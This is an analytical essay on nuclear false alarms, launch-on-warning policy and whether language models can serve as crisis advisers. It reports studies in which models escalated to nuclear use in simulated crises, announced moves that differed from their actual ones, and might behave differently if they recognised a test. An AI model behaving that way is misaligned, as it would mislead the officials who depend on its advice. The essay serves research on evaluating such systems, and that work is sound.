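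Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They note that 37 years without an accidental war would rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual probability above 8%, but nearly all of the range would remain possible. The comparison between policies is more reliable because the unknown launch probability affects both policies. Keeping submarines at a distance lowers the risk by giving people time to find the fault behind a false alarm.

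### Launching before the missiles land

Montoya and Kemp, whose simulations of attacks on American silos appeared in War on the Rocks, also make a logical argument against launching under attack. The United States will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it fires early. A policy of firing early therefore affects whether it fires at all only if the alarm is false, when firing would be a mistake.

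The argument depends on having enough weapons left afterwards. Let r be the share of the planned retaliation that would survive an attack, and L the harm of losing all of it. C_M in the threshold rule is then (1 − r) × L, so firing early is the better choice when

p × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × C_F.

If everything survives, r is 1 and the left side is zero, so Montoya and Kemp are right at any probability of attack below 100%. If only a tenth survives and that probability is 91%, firing early is better unless a mistaken launch is more than about nine times as bad as losing the means to retaliate. So for a state with vulnerable forces, the policy also matters when the alarm is true.

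The right value for L is not obvious. Retaliation can't bring back anyone killed in the attack, so much of its value lies in deterring the attack beforehand. American officials defended launch on warning as a deterrent. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, thought it would make a Soviet strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". In a directive published by the National Security Archive, President Reagan refused to rely on launch on warning irrevocably but wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure of the American response. If deterrence works through the opponent's uncertainty, a government can keep much of the benefit and still decide to wait when an alarm comes. Odom opposed the option altogether in 1979 because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough".

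China is the hardest case for Montoya and Kemp's argument, because for decades it had a small nuclear force and reason to fear a first strike. It now has the satellites and radars for what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike, a launch before the attacker's warheads explode. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably does not require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before launching, although it has the equipment to do so. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missed threats. A Chinese military university has also praised an official of the missile force for removing security measures that slowed command.

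Some Chinese experts worry about false alarms. Writing in the military's newspaper, one cited the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. But the remedies Richter and Tom found are mostly technical, such as better filtering of infrared signals and machine learning that fuses data from many sensors into one verdict. Fusion can suppress random noise and keep a system working when one sensor fails, but it can also hide where a verdict came from. A fused score of 99% might mean that satellite and radar readings matched, or that the software rated the satellite reading alone as very reliable. An adviser could avoid this by reporting each sensor's verdict alongside the combined one, which would take almost no extra time.

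Richter and Tom acknowledge that they can't be confident about such a secret system. They would change their view if fused outputs turned out to be only advisory, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders began to discuss false alarms more openly.

A small nuclear force justifies some haste, but perhaps not this much. Marsh estimated that radar confirmation takes three to seven minutes after a satellite detects a launch. Even a vulnerable state can usually wait for this confirmation if the attack comes from land-based missiles with a 30-minute flight. It may not have time if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. A state facing that threat would do better to hide or move its weapons than to rely on faster software.

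### No attack to detect

The record gives a rough idea of how often early warning systems raise false alarms, but not of how often they would detect a nuclear missile attack, because it contains no real attack.

Hayes reports that the American satellite warning base in Colorado detects between 6 and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and that recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. The satellites can clearly detect ordinary missiles, but a nuclear attacker might blind them first or use cruise missiles, which give off much less heat.

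The unknown detection rate matters most when a sensor gives no alert. Suppose both sensors in the example caught only 50% of wartime attacks instead of 99%. In quiet times, two alerts would still mean a 96% probability of attack, down from 99%. But in a severe crisis, with a base rate of 1 in 100, one alert followed by silence from the second sensor would leave the probability at 72%, not 9%. NORAD was right to be reassured by its silent radars in 1979, but in a crisis like this one, with such poor sensors, the same silence would be weak evidence that nothing was coming.

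## Whether language models lean toward escalation in simulated crises

No nuclear missile attack has ever occurred on which to test an AI adviser, so researchers have put language models into invented crises to see what they choose. Two studies from 2024 started the debate. In the first, Rivera and colleagues had five models govern invented nations. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) presented the results to policymakers. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered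 the models' choices. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both studies, said "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to the Cold War general famous for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Developers have since replaced the models of 2024, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

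Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose its own. It also publicly announced a move, which did not have to match the one it made. Both sides moved at once, so neither could react to the other's move that turn.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a score they could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for nuclear attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, and a limited nuclear strike 450. After each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a five-point lead in territory won the game.

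Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Any action scoring 125 or more, the level at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, had a 5% to 15% chance of jumping one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that took the action learned that the jump was an accident.

| Model | Nuclear signals (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threats (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
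|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 games, counting its game against itself twice. GPT-5.2's 14% is therefore two games, and accidents caused the escalation to strategic nuclear war in both. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of several battlefield strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately. It did so on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions said that the side striking first would probably survive.

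No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest action was returning their forces to the starting line, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules of the game explain part of it. A concession scored lower than every other action, so it lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much, and nobody earned anything by ending the crisis. The tournament also had no way to strike a bargain like the one in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey.

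Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the instructions invited models to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make an action more forceful and that each model's totals include them. Because an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike, the figures in the table partly reflect chance.

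### What the 95% counts

Many accounts of the tournament, including Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), say that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, which is much milder. The paper gives 95% for both. In 20 of the 21 games both sides sent nuclear signals, and in 20 of the 21 at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical use.

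The two counts are compatible. The tournament had 21 games with two sides each, or 42 sides in total. The table implies that 41 sides sent nuclear signals and 32 reached the tactical level, which is enough for at least one side to have reached it in 20 of the games. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

However, "tactical use" covers every action that scores 450 or more, including two that are only threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850) and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning (950). A model that went straight to one of these threats would count as having used tactical weapons without firing any. The rules discounted strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, which happened three times. The number of games with a nuclear strike may therefore be a little below 20.

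Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. According to the LessWrong critique's reading of Payne's chart, even the most aggressive model acted at the tactical level or above in at most 11% of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 9% chance of reaching that level, about 95% of games would include at least one such move. Nuclear use in 95% of games therefore doesn't mean that a model recommends it 95% of the time, though the lower rate per move should not reassure anyone who plans to consult an adviser thirty times in a crisis.

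The press has also repeated a 25% figure for how often opponents backed down. That figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions at the tactical level, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay for general readers, applies the 25% to tactical weapons, which makes them look more effective than they were.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

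GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with and without deadlines. Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
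| Median of its most forceful action per game | 175 | 900 |
| Average action | 78 | 200 |

The number of games is small, and if the deadline made no difference, a gap in the win record at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The change in nuclear behaviour is harder to attribute to chance. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

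It is less clear whether the deadline itself was responsible, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government, and the instructions included the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. Either way, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it a restrained adviser. Officials facing a missile warning have both a deadline and a frightening situation, so a model's restraint needs to be tested under those conditions.

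GPT-5.2's losses are relevant to the argument that opponents will exploit predictable restraint. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced mild actions and usually did what it had announced. Opponents learned that they could escalate without GPT-5.2 doing the same, and it lost to them despite having the larger share of nuclear power. When it played against itself, neither side used a nuclear weapon and the balance of territory moved by less than half a point. Restraint hurt GPT-5.2 against an aggressive opponent but did it almost no harm against a restrained one, as the deterrence and spiral models would predict.

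However, territory alone determined who won the game. A state that gave up a border region and so avoided a nuclear strike on its army counted as the loser, even though many governments would prefer that outcome to some of the victories.

### Forecasts before each move

The tournament's forecasts have received much less attention than its nuclear strikes, but they are better evidence of how a model might perform as an adviser. Each forecast predicted the opponent's next action, so its error can be measured against the opponent's actual move. In the table, a positive bias means that opponents acted more forcefully than the model expected.

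| Model | Average error (points) | Bias (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Opponent at least 200 points more forceful than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, while Gemini tended to overestimate them. Claude had almost no bias on average, though it made large errors in both directions. When it underestimated an opponent, it was off by an average of 172 points.

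GPT-5.2 was thus the most restrained model when there was no deadline, and also the one most inclined to expect restraint from others. Payne thinks it projected its own caution onto its opponents. If so, training a model to recommend milder actions might also make it doubt threats, even though the two are separate in principle. Three models are far too few to establish that. Another possible explanation is that opponents acted more forcefully against GPT-5.2 because its restraint let them.

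The worst forecasts resemble the Israeli failure of 1973. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats shortly before GPT-5.2 carried out a massive nuclear escalation. In one of these games, Gemini had observed that the "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat. Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. While leading by nearly four points, it took an earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and it lost when GPT-5.2 escalated.

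Points are an awkward measure of these errors because the steps on the ladder are uneven. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80. A model that expected an exercise and got an invasion would be only 40 points out, so its forecast would count as within 50 points. Israeli intelligence made roughly that mistake about the Egyptian army. A model that forecast a strategic threat when the opponent launched a strategic nuclear war would be 150 points out, although either would justify the highest state of alert.

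### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues used short questions instead of long games. Their benchmark, from August 2026, has 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control, whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, and whether it should intervene to stop another from doing so. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

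In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up the 8% to 23% of answers mentioned earlier, with Baidu's ERNIE lowest and the Chinese model GLM highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9% of its answers, but also recommended no escalation most often, at 58%, a pattern that an average escalation score would have hidden.

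The choice of country affected the models' answers more than the extra sentences did. Across all the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the adviser served North Korea and 10% when it served the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The models sometimes cited a country's nuclear policy, and a quarter of the explanations that the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

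Models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Even a model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers on only about 42% of prompts. However, it would give at least four matching answers on 82% of prompts, while the models tested did so on 67%. The inconsistency was therefore uneven, with stable answers on many prompts and close to random answers on others.

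On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, two officials who each ask it once will get conflicting advice 32% of the time, and neither will know that the model could have answered differently. Developers can reduce this variation with a setting that makes the model always give its most likely answer, but that would only hide how close the decision was. Asking the model many times and showing the official how the answers split would be more useful.

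A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

### One model in several tests

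Several of these studies included GPT-5.2, and its behaviour depended heavily on the test. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers. In the tournament, it reached the tactical level in one of six open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In Touchent's board game, it launched nuclear weapons in 93% to 100% of runs, whether its side was losing, level or comfortably ahead.

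The board game made launching very attractive. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, that a launch would win at once, and that the opponent could not retaliate. They did not mention civilians. Touchent framed the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Despite these incentives, the models differed. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and could win only by launching, but never when it was level or ahead. Mistral Large 3 launched every time in all three situations.

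In other experiments, the wording of a scenario changed how much models escalated. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented coercion by the United States as a real possibility. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell back to about its original level.

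Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one in the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so an official who read only the explanations might not notice that the recommended actions were becoming more severe.

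Some simulations end less violently than the tournament. The AI simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, most often ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining, and nuclear use usually stayed limited.

The newest models in these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released newer ones, so a government cannot assume that these rates apply to an adviser it might buy today. The rates also showed no steady trend with capability within one model family. When its side was losing, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in only 10% of Touchent's English runs, far less often than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

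### Training texts or the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that language models lean toward escalation because of the texts they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the public record. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders decide. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that nobody can easily tell how a model weighs such material.

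League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the games rather than the models. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

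League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since his players had menus and objectives and theirs at first had neither. The menu probably doesn't fully explain the escalation, because their own players escalated without one. Jensen and colleagues offer a little more evidence on the effect of menus. They repeated some questions with an extra option that let the model propose its own action. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, but they mostly proposed a combination of the listed options or a conditional version of one.

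The two explanations are also compatible. A model may learn from its training texts how states act when they want to win at all costs, and then act that way when its objective implies that it is in that situation. The tournament supports this combination. Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved differently under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently across scenarios, so both the model and the scenario matter. Elbaum and Panter's finding that a few dozen words of instruction reduced escalation supports it too, since the instruction did not change the training texts and they alone would not easily explain the effect.

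Payne suggests that training on human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until the prospect of certain defeat overcame that reluctance. He adds that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie say he blames this training for escalation in his paper, which is nearly the opposite of what he suggests.

League and Dawson propose separating the causes with an experiment that uses one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and varies only whether the player receives an objective and whether it picks from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 runs divided equally among the four combinations, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points between players with and without an objective. The effect in their own games looked much larger.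 A version in which players gain something by ending the crisis would also be worth adding, since the tournament offered no such reward.

If the experiment showed that objectives cause escalation, League and Dawson would conclude that earlier studies had measured the effects of the games' design rather than the models' own tendencies. That would be a reason to distrust the published rates, but it would reassure governments only a little, because they have objectives in a crisis and officials would probably describe them to an adviser. It would be more useful to know whether a model still escalates when the scenario includes the costs of war as well as the objective.

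### Escalation rates and error rates

These studies cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, because counting either error requires knowing whether the threat was real, and the scenarios do not establish that. The benchmark deliberately has no correct answers, partly because experts disagree about what a state should do. The board game has no threat to judge because the opponent has no nuclear weapons. In the tournament's first-strike scenario, a player is told in its instructions that its enemy is preparing to attack, but whether an attack comes depends on what another model decides later.

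An invented example shows why an escalation rate can't replace the missing figures. Suppose one military build-up in ten leads to an attack and the rest are exercises. The army calls up reserves before 90% of attacks and in 20% of exercises. It sets up field hospitals before 60% of attacks and in 10% of exercises, independently of whether it calls up reserves. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of attack is 75% if both signs appear, 18% if only the reserves do, 8% if only the hospitals do and under 1% if neither does. Two advisers calculate these probabilities correctly, but one recommends mobilising once the probability reaches 20% and the other once it reaches 10%.

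| Threshold for mobilising | Attacks caught | Exercises mistaken for attacks | Share of all build-ups in which the adviser recommends mobilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 27% |

The second adviser looks almost four times as escalatory as the first, although both assess the evidence equally well. This gap is wider than the one between the least and most forceful models in the benchmark. A third adviser that ignored the evidence and recommended mobilising at random in 7% of cases would have the same escalation rate as the first but would catch only 7% of attacks.

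When one model recommends force more often than another, the cause may be a higher estimate of the chance of attack, a lower standard of evidence for acting, or guesswork, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

### A test with known answers

To measure both false alarms and missed threats, test designers would first decide at random whether the build-up in each case was an attack or an exercise. They would then generate evidence using rates like those in the example, turn it into realistic reports, and give the model the same background information about past build-ups that a human analyst would have. The designers would know the right answer in every case, and could use the rates to calculate how probable an attack was given the evidence.

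The model would first estimate the probability of an attack. The testers would then state how bad a false alarm and a missed attack would be, and ask what to do. By repeating the case with a different severity for each error, they could check that the recommendation changed when it should and the probability stayed the same. They could also vary the deadline, the language and the country, which should not alter the estimate if the evidence is the same and the background information is equally relevant. The reports would have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognised the test might behave differently in a real crisis.

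To show with 95% confidence that a model's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, such a test would need about 3,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm. Jensen and colleagues collected more than a hundred times as many answers, so running the model on that many cases would be feasible. Writing the cases would be harder. The benchmark has only 76 basic escalation scenarios, and thousands of variations on the same story would share its peculiarities.

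Past crises would be more realistic tests than invented ones, but a model may remember how they ended. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that "predicted" the Yom Kippur War from the intelligence of October 1973 might also be remembering the outcome. Invented cases avoid this problem, but they test whether a model draws the right conclusion from rates that somebody chose, and nobody knows the true rates for nuclear attacks.

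Payne has already published the full results of the tournament, including each forecast and the move that followed. Researchers could use them to count how often a model forecast a nuclear strike that did not come and how often it failed to forecast one that did. The paper reports only large underestimates, the equivalent of missed threats, and gives no figure for large overestimates. Each forecast names a single action with high, medium or low confidence, so the counts would not show whether a model's probabilities were right, and the opponents were also language models. But the counts would give a first measure of both errors for the same models under the same conditions.

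Human analysts should also take the full test. In the example, even a perfect adviser with a threshold of 20% misses 46% of attacks, because the evidence is too weak for it to catch more without raising more false alarms. Anyone who saw only that figure would probably reject the adviser, though no analyst with the same reports and threshold could do better.

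## Whether a model's probabilities can be trusted for rare events

Tests on invented cases can't show whether a model's probabilities match what happens in the world. This is fairly easy to check for everyday political and economic events, which the best AI systems now forecast about as well as human experts. Nuclear attacks are so rare that the same check would take thousands of years.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

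A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was right, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Testers therefore collect many forecasts, group those with similar probabilities, and count how often the events in each group occurred. A graph of these frequencies against the stated probabilities is a reliability curve. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve runs along the diagonal.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. In this invented example, three advisers assess the same 20 military build-ups, six of which lead to attacks.

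| Adviser | Probability given to ten build-ups (5 attacks) | Probability given to the other ten (1 attack) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

Advisers B and C discriminate equally well, because both rate the same ten build-ups as more dangerous. But attacks follow only half of the build-ups to which C assigns a 90% probability. C is so overconfident that it scores worse than A, which doesn't distinguish between build-ups.

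The score equals the unpredictability of the events, minus the forecaster's discrimination, plus its calibration error. For C, that is 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.25. B has the same unpredictability and discrimination but no calibration error.

The squaring in the Brier score makes honesty the best policy. If an adviser's best estimate is p and it reports q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

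The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gets the best expected score. A rule that uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference is not proper. With a best estimate of 30%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42 under that rule, while a report of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Developers who trained a model on that rule would teach it to report certainty when it is unsure. The logarithmic penalty commonly used to train classifiers is proper, like the squared penalty.

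### Officials and analysts

Most national security officials score badly on such tests. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They could tell to some extent which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores.

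The officials also tended to be too ready to believe whatever statement they were considering, a bias toward false positives. For example, Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to each such pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. An official may therefore put the chance of an attack higher when asked whether a signal is an attack than when asked whether it is a false alarm.

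*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found almost the opposite in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on difficult and important questions. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

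The two groups worked under very different conditions. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects, mostly about present facts, while the Canadian analysts were writing reports for policymakers. The surveys show the intuitions that officials bring to a crisis, which matter when there is no time for a report. Those intuitions can improve. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for those who did not.

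Neither study provides much evidence about rare events. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that about 40% or 60% of the events in their 2014 sample happened. The scale also had no step between 0 and 10%, so the analysts could not have reported a 1% chance of war.

Corrections based on common events can do harm when officials apply them to rare ones. Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they consider unlikely as closer to a 40% chance than a 10% one. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, a country that applied this advice to nuclear warnings would disperse its forces whenever an attack seemed unlikely. Mandel and Barnes's correction would instead push analysts' forecasts toward the extremes, turning 10% into 0 and 90% into 100%. A 10% warning, which justified raising the alert level under the same thresholds, would then be treated as no warning at all.

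Few governments could say which correction their own analysts need, because most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

### Contests between models and people

AI forecasters have improved quickly. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute cautioned that it was extrapolating from superforecasters' predictions it had last collected in 2024.

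Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the people in the 2024 test worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points out that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was shown. The leading systems may also be copying market prices. That would matter for an adviser in a crisis, because a classified missile warning has no market price.

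The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live contests that use fresh human forecasts and hide them from the bots. A score of zero means that the ten best bots, as a team, did as well as ten professional forecasters. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer contest, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals win by "a large margin", but the two latest contests do not support this.

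These results measure overall accuracy, so a system could match the professionals by discriminating better while calibrating worse. Earlier models were often poorly calibrated. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions and mostly did worse than they would have by always giving the base rate.

It can also be hard to ask a model for a probability unambiguously. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) asked four models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better. If its probabilities had always been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34, even with complete certainty in every wrong answer. The published examples include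 one "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85. The models probably sometimes gave the chance of "yes" and sometimes their confidence in the answer. A warning system with the same ambiguity could record a "no attack" given with 0.85 confidence as an 85% chance of attack.

### What training does to stated confidence

When a model is trained on human feedback, people usually rate its forecasts before the outcomes are known, so their ratings are not a proper scoring rule and do not guarantee honest probabilities. The forecasting contests test only finished models, so they can't show how much this training distorts a model's confidence.

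Training on real outcomes seems to help. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, describes a small model trained on questions with known outcomes. It scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen, against 0.211 for a much larger model without that training (lower is better). Some of the improvement may have come from better discrimination rather than better calibration. Adjusting the finished forecasts tests calibration more directly, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. Fitting such an adjustment to past results improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

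Methods that win forecasting contests may work poorly for rare threats. The review found that 38% of prize-winning bot makers set a minimum and a maximum for their forecasts, and that these limits were associated with better results among the winners. The limits prevent a disastrous score when a bot misreads a question, but an adviser with a 1% minimum can never report a 0.1% chance of attack. Metaculus also tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible for most questions, but Israeli intelligence made much the same assumption before the surprise attack of October 1973.

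### Forecasting wars

Results on armed conflict are less encouraging, though they come mostly from older models. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level within a month. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted such a rise in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, such as Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no such rise in the 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

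A simple statistical formula that used recent violence, but not the country's name, caught all five. Its reported precision implies that it also raised 17 false alarms in those countries. The comparison is a little unfair, since the formula had recent figures and the models did not. But when Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, GPT-4o caught three of the five and both models did worse overall. Their forecasts seem to have depended on the country rather than the month. An average over all 22 countries would have hidden that each model was useless in some of them, with errors in opposite directions.

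*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gave newer models far more to read about the 2026 war with Iran. The models received the news available at 11 moments and were asked 42 questions whose answers came later. They reasoned more reliably about oil, gas and shipping than about political intentions. On 27 February, the day before the strikes began, all of them treated American strikes as imminent. Yet when asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent.

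The models also gave the use of nuclear weapons a very low probability, and nobody used any. That outcome doesn't show whether the estimates were good, because it would be almost as likely if the true probability were 5% as if it were 0.005%.

### Three thousand quiet cases

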